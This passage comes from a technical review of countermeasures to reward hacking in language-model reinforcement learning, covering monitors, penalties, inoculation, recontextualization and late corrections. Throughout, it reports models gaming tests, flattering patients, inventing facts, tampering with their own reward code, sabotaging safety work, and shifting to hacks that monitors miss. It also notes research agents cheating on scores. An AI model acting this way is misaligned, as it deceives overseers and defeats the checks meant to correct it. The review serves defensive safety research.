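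Later training weakened these effects. After realistic fine-tuning or RL for helpfulness and harmlessness, models trained on documents that described Claude as a reward hacker no longer tried to overwrite tests, and with one small exception they were no more deceptive than the others. Some milder differences remained. Models trained on documents that described Claude as honest still hacked less after RL, but not after supervised fine-tuning.

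In a follow-up, the researchers gave models supervised training that left them with very little reward-seeking, then trained them with RL in a toy environment that rewarded hacking. Models that had earlier been trained on text about a hacking Claude became much more reward-seeking than the others. So the influence of training data can seem to disappear during fine-tuning and return in RL, as the influence of the hacked demonstrations did in the arithmetic game. The researchers call the work preliminary.

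### When the model agrees and still gets worse

Models that learn to hack in RL can become misaligned in unrelated situations, an example of emergent misalignment. An earlier remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during RL that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still hacks, but it is less likely to take the hacking as a sign that it is a bad actor in general. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether documents given before RL could have the same effect, which would help when someone else controls the later training.

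In one experiment, Llama-3.3-70B was trained on about 56,000 generated documents that present reward hacking as a way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. The training worked by every test of belief. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debate, and approved of its own hacks more than the original model did. It then went through RL on coding problems that had incorrect tests and included hints about how to exploit them.

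The misalignment score combined results from conversations with an automated auditor and from two scenarios, one tempting the model to blackmail someone and the other to frame a colleague. It ranged from 0 to 1, with higher scores being worse. Hacking models that had read the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all worse than hacking models without any countermeasure, which scored between 0.25 and 0.36. An inoculation prompt during RL kept misalignment about as low as in models that never learned to hack.

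The documents also sped up the hacking, and in nearly every run the model was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. This fits the Anthropic result, since the documents both explained hacks and recommended them. It provides little evidence about documents that argue against hacking, which Jose and Stastny did not test. They were trying to separate hacking from its wider effects, not to prevent it.

Their explanation is that a model learns to associate hacking with bad character in pretraining, and that a few hundred million tokens are too few to break the link. In a second experiment, they taught the model to associate hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, and after RL the hacking models did reason that way more often. They say the main limits are that they used one model, one environment and a fairly small set of documents. Some of the extra misalignment in the blackmail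 scenario was also present before RL, but the documents still increased misalignment when that scenario was left out.

Interviews with the model before RL would have suggested that the documents had worked, and only RL showed that they had not, so a developer can't rely on interviews alone to judge whether acting early was enough. Xiaomi's mid-training examples show the model correcting a hack during a task instead of telling it what to believe, but they were not tested separately, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

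### How early in pretraining

Efforts to influence RL could start even earlier, during pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for this. The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to prevent offensive language, personal information and badly formatted code. In the best method, a program scored each sentence or line and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model saw both kinds of text but learned to tell them apart, and the researchers then asked it for the good kind. This reduced the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

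Korbak and colleagues also compared using markers from the start of training with adding them only after a model had trained normally on the first half or first nine tenths of the text. On the measure of personal information, where lower is better, the scores were 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the second half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. They concluded that it is better to teach good behaviour from the start than to have a model learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it.

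The study's design cannot fully establish this. The model that started late also saw less marked text, ten times less in the last case, so the gap may come from the amount of correction rather than its timing. No model in the study exploited a flawed score. The study shows that early feedback is a good use of a fixed training budget, but a developer correcting a hack can extend the budget.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the starting point more carefully. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety material at the start, after 20% of training, or after 60%. The material consisted of harmful text rewritten to explain the danger, dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and, in some runs, a tag marking unsafe content. Before introducing it, they trained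 the models only on safe text. They trained a fourth model on safe text throughout, without the safety material.

With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% complied least with harmful requests, and the one trained only on safe text complied most. After further training on harmless mathematics, which tends to erode refusals, the model that started at 20% held up best. When the researchers instead used a sampling method that rejects continuations the model rates as likely to be unsafe, starting at the beginning worked best, presumably because the model had more practice associating the tag with unsafe text.

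Starting earlier therefore does not always help, and the best time to start depends on how developers will use the model. The amount of safety material again varied with the starting point, but Sam and colleagues note that more of it did not consistently produce a safer model. They measured responses to harmful requests, not reward hacking, so developers cannot use the percentages to decide when to add material about hacks.

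Filtering worked in the arithmetic game, but pretraining on safe text alone did poorly, probably because fine-tuning demonstrations and pretraining text teach different things. Demonstrations show the model what to do, so a hack among them teaches it to hack. Pretraining text also teaches the model what harmful behaviour is, and a model that has never seen such behaviour may not recognise a request for it. If this also holds for reward hacking, developers should delete hacks from demonstrations but keep explained or corrected examples of them elsewhere. Nobody has directly compared the two approaches for hacks.

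### Whether caution before RL can make hacking worse

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that the usual precaution can backfire. In direct preference optimization, the training on pairs of responses described earlier, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Developers might expect such a cautious model to hack less in later RL. Sahoo and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B with β at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each further on school mathematics problems, with three small reward models supplying the proxy reward. The true reward was the share of correct answers. They measured hacking by the gap

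$$G(t) = \frac{r_{\text{proxy}}(t)}{|r_{\text{proxy}}(0)| + \varepsilon} - \frac{r_{\text{true}}(t)}{|r_{\text{true}}(0)| + \varepsilon}$$

where *r*(*t*) is a reward at step *t* and ε is a tiny number, about 10⁻⁷, that prevents division by zero. The gap is positive when the proxy reward has grown more than the true reward, relative to where each began. Adding up only the positive gaps over the run gave 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so the measured damage rose with β.

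The evidence for this is weak. It comes from only three settings, and three values fall in a predicted order by chance one time in six. The gap was also negative for most of training, which means the true reward was growing more than the proxy.

The lowest hacking figure, from the run with the smallest β, may be an artifact of the formula. The gap in that run fell as low as minus 3 million. A number that large can arise if the model happened to get no answers right in the first measurement, because the formula then divides every later accuracy by about 10⁻⁷. A later accuracy of 36% would produce a gap of that size. In such a run, any step with a correct answer counts as strongly negative and is left out of the total, so the least cautious model would appear to hack least regardless of how much it actually hacked.

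The evidence is also weak for the mechanism Sahoo and colleagues suggest, which is that a larger β makes the model's responses less varied, and so easier to steer into the reward models' blind spots. Entropy, a measure of this variety, was almost the same in all three models before the second stage, and it rose slightly in the most cautious one during that stage. β also set the strength of a penalty in the second stage, so the runs differed in more than their earlier training.

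These three runs give a developer little reason to avoid cautious preference training before RL. The general worry is still reasonable, since training that looks protective can change how a model learns later, but the documents in *Shallow Beliefs* are a better example of this effect.

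## Countermeasures kept on throughout reinforcement learning

However well a developer prepares the data and tasks, a model that improves during RL may find exploits that nobody found beforehand. A countermeasure that stays on during RL can act on these exploits as they appear. Researchers have tried four kinds: penalising rollouts that a monitor flags, dropping those rollouts from the update, altering GRPO's advantages, and changing each rollout's prompt so that the model does not learn hacking as a general habit.

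### Penalising a hack and dropping it

In the coding task of Wong and colleagues, a successful hack earns a reward of 3.5, so a penalty of 3.0 leaves a flagged hack with 0.5, the same as a wrong answer. Dropping a flagged rollout removes it from the batch, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it.

If a group contains one flagged hack and 15 failures, the penalty leaves all 16 rollouts with a reward of 0.5, so the group contributes nothing to the update. The same is true if the developer drops the hack and compares the rest only with each other. The two methods differ only when the group also contains honest solutions. With one flagged hack, three solutions and 12 failures, the penalised hack has an advantage of about −0.5 and becomes less likely, while a dropped hack has no effect. A penalty of this size therefore discourages hacking only on problems that the model can sometimes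 solve. A hack that the monitor misses keeps its full reward under both methods.

### When an honest attempt earns more than a hack

Wong and colleagues explain how well their penalties worked by comparing the average reward of hacking with that of an honest attempt. Take a monitor that is right 90% of the time. A hack earns 3.5 and loses 3.0 in nine cases out of ten:

$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3.0 = 0.8$$

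By the time hacking breaks out, the model solves about 35% of the problems it honestly attempts. Without a monitor, an honest attempt would earn 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55 on average. The monitor wrongly penalises one in ten, which costs 0.3 and leaves about 1.25, so honest work pays better. (Wong and colleagues describe the false alarms as falling on correct attempts, but 1.25 follows only if they fall on all honest attempts, right or wrong. If they fell only on correct ones, the average would be about 1.45.)

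The same comparison works for any monitor. Let *s* be the solve rate, *P* the penalty, *r* the share of hacks that the monitor flags (its recall) and *f* the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. An honest attempt earns more than a hack when

$$0.5 + 3s - fP > 3.5 - rP, \quad\text{that is,}\quad P\,(r - f) > 3\,(1 - s)$$

If the monitor makes both kinds of error equally often, its accuracy *a* equals *r*, and *f* is 1 − *a*. With a penalty of 3.0, the condition becomes

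$$a > 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

The break-even accuracy, at which a hack and an honest attempt earn the same, is thus 82.5% at a solve rate of 35% and 90% at a solve rate of 20%. The table extends the calculation to penalties half and twice as large.

| Penalty | Model never solves the problem | Solves 20% | Solves 35% | Solves 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | 100% |
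| 3.0 | 100% | 90% | 82.5% | 75% |
| 6.0 | 75% | 70% | 66% | 62.5% |

The monitor must be most accurate when the model solves the fewest problems, as at the start of training. Qwen3-4B begins at about 20%, where a 90% accurate monitor makes the two options equal. If honest solving then improves, a less accurate monitor is enough. If hacking displaces honest solving, the monitor must be more accurate again. In the coding runs of Beigi and colleagues, the share of solutions passing the full tests fell to 12%, and at that rate a penalty of 3.0 would need a monitor that is more than 94% accurate.

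An average solve rate also doesn't show how the model does on the hardest problems, which matter because GRPO compares rollouts on the same problem. On problems the model never solves, a hack still earns 0.8 on average under a 90% monitor with a penalty of 3.0, while an honest attempt earns 0.2. A penalty of 3.75 would make the two equal. This is another reason to include easier problems, which reduced hacking in both monitored and unmonitored runs.

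The first row of the table agrees with Wong and colleagues' finding that a halved penalty did nothing to stop hacking, because even a hack that is always caught still earns 2.0. Larger penalties suppressed hacking better, but when the penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution and scaled by the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated, meaning that the share of correct answers fell below half its level before training.

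Real monitors rarely make both kinds of error equally often, and the condition depends on recall minus the false alarm rate. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. The difference is 0.55, but at a solve rate of 35%, a penalty of 3.0 requires 0.65. If the developer lowers the monitor's threshold so that it catches 85% of hacks and wrongly flags 15% of honest attempts, the difference is 0.70, which is enough. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend a sensitive monitor that raises many false alarms over a cautious one.

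### Results in three environments

Their first monitors for the coding task did poorly. One was a probe trained on data from other tasks, and the other was a judge, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, given a general description of reward hacking. With a penalty based on either monitor, the model still hacked in most runs. With the judge, it ended up slightly better at solving problems than before training, and with the probe, slightly worse.

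Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by reversing a random share of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate before training. The break-even calculation assumes this kind of random error, so its percentages are minimums for a real monitor. Accuracy measured in advance also did not predict which judge would work best. Four judges scored about the same on a fixed test, but the model trained against GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, solved 19.4% of problems afterwards, compared with 12.7% for the model trained against Qwen3 235B.

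The second environment is a medical chat. Patients ask a question and suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns a reward of 1.0 for matching a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. The model learned to flatter even though a correct answer always earns a higher reward than flattery. A model that always agreed with the patient would average 0.75, while Qwen3-4B answered only about a quarter of these questions correctly before training.

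In the third environment, the model writes short biographies and is rewarded for detail, accuracy and quality. It learned to invent facts because the extra detail raised its reward more than the inaccuracy lowered it. For both environments, Wong and colleagues compared a basic monitor with an improved one. The improved version had a more sensitive threshold and some easier training examples. It also used a stronger judge or, for probes, dropped flagged responses instead of penalising them. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to training without a monitor.

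| Environment and monitor | Hacking with the basic monitor | Hacking with the improved monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In the medical chat, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not measurably lower it. The biography probe did much worse because it caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during RL. Easier examples and dropping made it slightly less effective, so the advice does not hold everywhere.

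Wong and colleagues conclude that no method they tested fully stopped hacking without some loss of performance. These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model, with loopholes that the experimenters built or chose themselves.

### A small penalty with an exact detector

In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game, every hack changes the test or the problem's numbers or target, so a program can detect hacks by comparing the files with the originals. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned to hack from its fine-tuning demonstrations, with penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. A correct solution received a reward of 1, a hack received 1 minus the penalty, and a failure received 0. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and the true reward recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties were more effective at reducing hacking.

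Even after the penalties, a hack here earned more reward than a failure, so the penalties worked only because honest solutions were available and earned more than hacks. An honest attempt earns more reward on average when the solve rate is above 75% with the smallest penalty, 50% with the middle one and 25% with the largest. Small penalties are therefore a poor choice for hard tasks.

The benefit extended to ordinary programming problems. Among solutions to HumanEval problems that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks was 0.38 without a penalty and fell to 0.15 as the penalty increased. On a set of LeetCode problems, the share fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The HumanEval share had been 0.03 before this training, so the penalty prevented much, but not all, of the spread. No penalty reached the true reward that filtering the demonstrations had achieved.

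Instructions against hacking did worse than the penalties. Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence to each prompt telling the model not to modify the test file, and also tried a sterner version warning that any such attempt would invalidate the solution. Both suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did, but the true reward settled near 40% with the milder version and fell to zero with the sterner one. A developer who tracked only the hacking rate would have chosen the sterner version.

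### Altering the advantage

The monitors so far judge each rollout separately. *From Rebound to Remedy*, by Wu and Tang, instead scores each rollout relative to the others in its group. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the speaker takes a shortcut, none of them about programming. From 60 of the pairs, they computed the average difference in the model's internal activations, which gives a direction in activation space associated with shortcuts. A rollout's shortcut score *s*ᵢ measures how far its activations point in that direction. (Wu and Tang write that they take the activations from the end of the prompt, but all 16 rollouts share the prompt, so they presumably mean the end of the response.)

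They then compare each score with the group's mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation σ:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\max(\sigma,\ 0.1)}$$

Rollouts with a negative *z* keep their reward. For the others, Wu and Tang tried two changes, with a strength α:

$$\text{additive: } r'_i = r_i - \alpha z_i \qquad\quad \text{multiplicative: } r'_i = r_i\,\big(1 - \alpha L(z_i)\big)$$

Here *L* is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at *z* = 0 towards 1. GRPO then computes the advantages from the changed rewards. If the change came after normalisation instead, the group's mean and standard deviation would still reflect the hacks' unpenalised rewards.

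With α = 2, the setting they chose, the effect depends on how common hacking already is. Suppose that all hacks in a group of 16 have one shortcut score and all other rollouts a lower one. A successful hack, which would have earned 3.5, then earns the following:

| Hacks in the group | *z* of each hack | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | −4.2 | −3.4 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
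| 8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 2.3 | −1.0 |

A failure earns 0.5, so the additive version stops giving hacks a lower reward than failures once about five of the 16 rollouts are hacks. The multiplicative version still works at higher rates of hacking, but it also needs some rollouts that aren't hacks. If all 16 were hacks, about half would fall below the group's average score and keep their full reward. Both versions are therefore much better suited to preventing hacking than to correcting a model that already hacks on nearly every attempt.

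The results are consistent with this. The table gives the percentage of rollouts that hack when models can edit the test function, and the percentage of LeetCode problems they solve when they cannot. The bottom row is for models that never had access to the tests during training.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
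| No countermeasure | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Additive change | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Multiplicative change | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No loophole | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The judge was Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, with a general prompt asking whether the rollout exploited the evaluator. The multiplicative change resulted in 7 to 9 percentage points less hacking than the judge. On Qwen3 models, the change cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% with 4 billion parameters and from 75.2% to 16.0% with 8 billion, but there was no judge for comparison. Wu and Tang give single figures without ranges, so small differences may be due to chance. In every case, hacking remained well above the level of a model trained without the loophole.

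The multiplicative change is also harsher than a discount, because at α = 2 it removes the whole reward, or more, from every rollout with an above-average shortcut score, including honest solutions in groups without hacks. Yet in training without a loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the change and 15.2% without it. This is probably because the shortcut score has little to do with correctness among honest attempts, so the change adds noise without favouring wrong answers.

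### Changing the prompt during training

A training update makes an output more likely in response to a particular prompt. Rewarding a hack therefore teaches the model to hack unasked if the prompt forbids cheating or doesn't mention it, but teaches something closer to following instructions if the prompt asks for the hack. Inoculation prompting relies on this difference, so developers ask for the hack in training prompts and remove the request after training.

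Khalifa and colleagues tested inoculation with a sentence that pointed out the loophole in the arithmetic game and explained how to use it. During training, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly every attempt. Without the sentence, they almost never did. But a model that spends its training hacking gets little practice at the task, and the true reward was low early in training and recovered only partly. Inoculation therefore limits the wider harm from a hack, as it did in Jose and Stastny's test for misalignment, but does not restore the honest training that the hack displaced.

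*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) uses two prompts for each rollout. The model writes its response to a prompt that discourages the unwanted behaviour, such as one ending with an instruction to be honest. The experimenters compute the reward as usual, but for the update they replace the prompt with one that permits or requests the behaviour, such as an instruction to lie. The update then treats an honest response as honesty despite permission to lie, and a lie as following the prompt. Unlike inoculation, this keeps the model practising honest responses.

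They tested the method with GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B, using a lie detector that caught 70% of lies and a reward model that preferred undetected lies to the truth. Four combinations of prompts all gave a higher true reward than ordinary training. The method depended on the contrast between the two prompts. In another experiment, on tasks with a flawed measure of success, using the same prompt to write answers and to train on them increased cheating, even when that prompt discouraged it. Reversing the prompts, so that the model wrote answers under one that encouraged cheating and trained under one that did not, produced a reward hacker even when the rewards were perfectly accurate. A general request to exploit the evaluation worked better than a request for the specific exploit, so a developer may need only a rough idea of what will go wrong. In this experiment and one on programming, they fine-tuned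 GPT-4.1-mini on its best-scoring answers instead of using GRPO.

Recontextualization is less useful when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training lowered the deception rate from 11.2% to 4.4% and reached a true reward of 1.90, while recontextualization lowered the rate to 6.0% and reached a true reward of 1.71. Recontextualization also reduced instruction-following somewhat in some tests, probably because training on mismatched prompts and answers teaches the model that instructions matter less. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that the benefit may fade in long runs, though they have not seen this happen.

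### Zeroed rewards at a larger scale

In the largest example in this report, Xiaomi kept a countermeasure on throughout RL when training its two *MiMo-V2.6* models. For most of the coding tasks, a second model that could access the code and run tests examined all 16 attempts at a task together. When it found evidence that an attempt depended on a leaked or published solution, it set that attempt's reward to zero. Xiaomi then recalculated the group's mean reward and the advantages, so a hack that had passed the tests counted as a failure.

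Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts, but the earlier cleaning of the tasks may account for much of that. Xiaomi did not report a run that left out only the zeroing, but it did train the smaller model on code alone with and without this grader. Without the grader, the model increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed validation checks and changed settings in ways specific to the evaluation, and its responses grew much longer. Xiaomi did not measure the share of hacks in this comparison. The grader also ranked the quality of correct solutions, so the zeroing may not have caused the difference.

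Grading took 12.7% of the computing cost of RL for the larger model, or about $330,000 of $2.6 million. This covered ranking solutions as well as catching hacks. The grader compared attempts only when some had passed and others had failed, so if all 16 attempts at a task had hacked successfully, they would not have been graded, though such a group would not have changed the model either.

### Penalties that change as new hacks appear

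A fixed monitor covers the hacks its designers anticipated, whereas Dynalize, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores and looks for bad patterns that the reward model seems to reward. It may propose one new penalty if it finds the pattern in at least two groups. A smaller model then checks every rollout against the current list of penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the rollout's score. Dynalize removes a penalty when sampled rollouts no longer trigger it.

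The experimenters trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on counselling and on creative writing, and used outside benchmarks to measure quality. The reward model's score rose throughout ordinary training, but the benchmark scores peaked and then fell.

| Task and benchmark | Ordinary training: best checkpoint | Ordinary training: last 50 steps | Dynalize: best checkpoint | Dynalize: last 50 steps |
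|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing, EQ-Bench | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have avoided the decline, but Dynalize ended higher than that point.

The counselling run also gives some evidence about timing. Habits that were rare when Dynalize found them disappeared within a few steps, and their penalties came off the list. The most common habits declined but persisted at a low rate until the end. This is consistent with hacks being easier to suppress while they are rare, although the reward model may simply have favoured the common habits more strongly. Replies that began with "Okay" spread as quickly as in ordinary training until the penalty list included them, which shows that a countermeasure can be long delayed when someone must first notice the problem.

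Repairing the reward model once did not solve the problem. The experimenters added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the habits they had found to the reward model's original 30,000, then trained the policy again. Quality rose and then fell as before, and most of the habits the policy learned this time were different.

### The objection to training against a monitor

The main objection to these methods is that long training against a monitor can teach a model to satisfy the monitor rather than stop reward hacking. There is evidence of this risk from three runs by Wong and colleagues, in which the accuracy of the judge that set the penalties fell by 43%. The result may be harder to deal with than an open hack, because a developer who trains without a monitor can at least easily recognise that the run is contaminated.

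Developers can drop flagged rollouts instead of penalising them, which gives the model less to learn from. When Wong and colleagues did this with a probe, they found no sign that the model had adapted its activations to the probe, though it still hacked in some runs. Dropping rollouts did not have this benefit with judges. Penalties that are too weak let the hack spread, and penalties that dominate the reward make adaptation more likely, so developers need a penalty between the two. A good monitor and an ample supply of solvable problems make this easier, because both reduce the penalty needed for honest work to earn more reward than hacking.

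Developers can also keep some checks out of training, so that no update rewards the model for passing them. Khalifa and colleagues did this with the true reward in their main experiments, and the benchmarks in the Dynalize study served the same purpose. The held-out check has to be a different kind of check from the monitor. Wong and colleagues tried three other judges that had not been used in training, and those judges' accuracy fell by 30 to 34%, nearly as much as that of the judge used for the penalties. A full test suite, an exact comparison of files or a human review of a sample is less likely to share a judge's weaknesses. If the monitor flags few hacks and the held-out check finds many, the developer knows that the monitor has stopped working.

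The objection is therefore a reason to prefer closing a loophole over monitoring it, and to audit any monitor during the run. It is a weaker argument for waiting to act, because hacking took over in all ten unmonitored runs on the standard coding problems.

### Hacks that no monitor detects

Continuous prevention is most useful when the monitor is good and honest solutions are available from the beginning. The model then spends its training on the task, and the developer doesn't have to undo an established habit of reward hacking. However, continuous prevention requires checking every rollout, penalises some legitimate work, and usually reduces performance somewhat.

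All of this applies only to hacks that someone can detect. If the monitor never recognises a hack, it makes that hack slightly more attractive, because its false alarms still lower the average reward for honest attempts. In the coding task with a 35% solve rate and 10% false alarms, such a hack still earns 3.5, while the average honest attempt drops from 1.55 to 1.25. Prompt changes are a partial exception, because a general request can cover exploits that nobody has listed, but a developer still needs some way of detecting hacks to know whether the change worked. A run can therefore finish with a low reported hacking rate and still contain a hack that the developer will find only by testing the finished model in other ways.

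## Correcting only at the end of training

A developer who corrects only at the end can fix the reward and continue RL, fine-tune the model on honest solutions, or rely on general alignment training, which teaches honesty and good conduct without targeting any particular exploit.

Each option requires different knowledge. To repair a reward, the developer needs to know where the flaw is. To collect honest solutions, the developer needs answers they can trust but doesn't have to understand the flaw. General alignment training requires neither, but it reduces hacking only if the model applies what it learns about how to behave in general to the tasks where it hacks.

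*IR³* (2026) describes several ways to correct a model that learned to hack a reward model. The method estimates what the training rewarded and splits the estimate into a clean part and a hacking part. The developer can then train on the clean part alone, subtract the hacking part as a penalty, or hold the hacking part below a fixed limit. To avoid further RL, they can instead fine-tune on responses that score well on the clean part and poorly on the hacking part. Training on the clean part also penalizes drift from the starting model, which protects the model's abilities but probably slows the correction, because the starting model is the one that hacks.

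### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting until the end of training to correct hacks is that a monitor used in training changes which hacks the model learns. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* trained Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic game of Khalifa and colleagues. The monitor could detect one kind of hack, replacing the test with one that always passes, but not two others, deleting the rule that each number be used once and swapping in an easier problem. Without a countermeasure, the model replaced the test in most attempts. With a penalty for flagged hacks, it stopped replacing the test and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

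A smaller experiment in the same study shows the effect clearly. A model with 135 million parameters answered simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earned a small bonus for using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed". The model often used both "indeed" and "actually" when there was no countermeasure, but consistently used "indeed" when there was a penalty.

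In the arithmetic game, a developer who waited until the end of training would have found the hack in a form that the monitor could recognise. Penalising the model with the same monitor would remove this advantage, because it would push the model towards the hacks that the monitor misses. To keep the advantage, the developer would have to correct the model in some other way, such as with honest solutions or a repaired test, and use the monitor only to check the result.

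Waiting also means the developer doesn't have to guess which hacks will appear, but by the end of training it will know only about those its tests have brought out. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved by attacking only the permitted targets.

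The remaining argument is economy, since a single round of late training might reduce several faults at once.

### How much a correction removes

Correcting known reward hacking late in training can leave behind some of the more serious misbehaviour it led to. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of increasingly serious ways to game a task, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. In a small share of attempts it rewrote that code, a behaviour called reward tampering, though nobody had trained it to. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not end it.

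The most favourable recent evidence for correcting at the end comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for corrections. For up to 48 hours, an agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. The ten target failures included deception, sycophancy, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and reward hacking. The agents could not use a stronger model to write training data, and most of their methods used the target model's own answers.

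The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents optimised the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks per failure, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. For example, closing 50%, 50% and 2% of three gaps scores 17%, while the ordinary average is 34%. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly harmed general ability.

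Scores improved on all ten failures, and the top method for each beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Most of the gains also appeared in conversations with an automated auditor and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the failures were not eliminated. In two later runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The best method's score is also somewhat inflated because it was the highest of roughly 150 attempts.

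For reward hacking, the researchers used Qwen3.5-2B as its developer released it, and none of the ten failures was a hack they had watched a model learn. The benchmarks tested whether the model would exploit information about how its answer would be scored, and whether it would tamper with a grading rubric. The benchmark hidden from the agents was a set of text adventures in which the model chooses between points and ethical conduct. The results therefore show that brief training can shift a released model's existing tendencies, but not that it can reverse hundreds of steps of rewarded hacking.

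Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains survive extensive RL on other tasks. This matters because Beigi and colleagues' corrected coding model hacked in few rollouts until the flawed tests returned, then quickly relapsed.

The corrections also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The correction for reward hacking lowered the score on another ability test, apparently school mathematics, by 10 points. These losses passed the check because each test had only 200 or 300 questions, too few to detect drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points.

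A further experiment provides the best support for correcting many faults at once. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some supervised training on alignment but little of Anthropic's later alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, and needed only about 2,400 examples. A late correction can evidently address many failures with few examples, at least when developers already know how to measure those failures.

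Agents that search for corrections automatically can also cheat. Chen and colleagues caught their agents doing so in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported method, but choosing a late correction by its benchmark score still means optimising for a proxy.

### Corrections that work only in some situations

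General alignment training may fix the model's behaviour only in the situations it covers. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models that had learned to hack coding tasks also became deceptive and sabotaged safety work. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that after the researchers applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks. A later post, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, lists more diverse safety training, preventing the hacking, and inoculation prompting among the measures that did work in that study. This suggests that alignment training has to include tasks like those in which the model learned to hack.

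*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in small fine-tuning experiments. After a countermeasure, some models showed no misalignment on standard tests but became misaligned when the prompt contained cues that resembled the harmful training data. Further training after the harmful examples was one of the countermeasures that left this weakness, though it made the models misbehave less often even when the cues were present. For a model that hacked in RL, the natural cue is a coding task with tests it can edit, so a developer should check the correction on such tasks as well as in conversation.

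Epifano repaired models that had trained on bad medical advice, using correct answers either to the same questions or to other medical questions. The two repairs reduced misaligned answers almost equally, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points (95% interval −1.5 to +1.3). A developer who has correct examples from the same subject may therefore not need to find the examples that taught a fault before correcting it.

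### Steering during training and afterwards

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, provides a rare comparison of acting during and after training within one study. The experimenters fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on data that made them more malicious, more sycophantic or more inclined to invent facts. For each trait they computed a direction *v* in the model's internal activations, much as Wu and Tang did for shortcuts, and could then steer the model by changing its activations *h*:

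$$\text{after training: } h \leftarrow h - \alpha v \qquad\quad \text{during training: } h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

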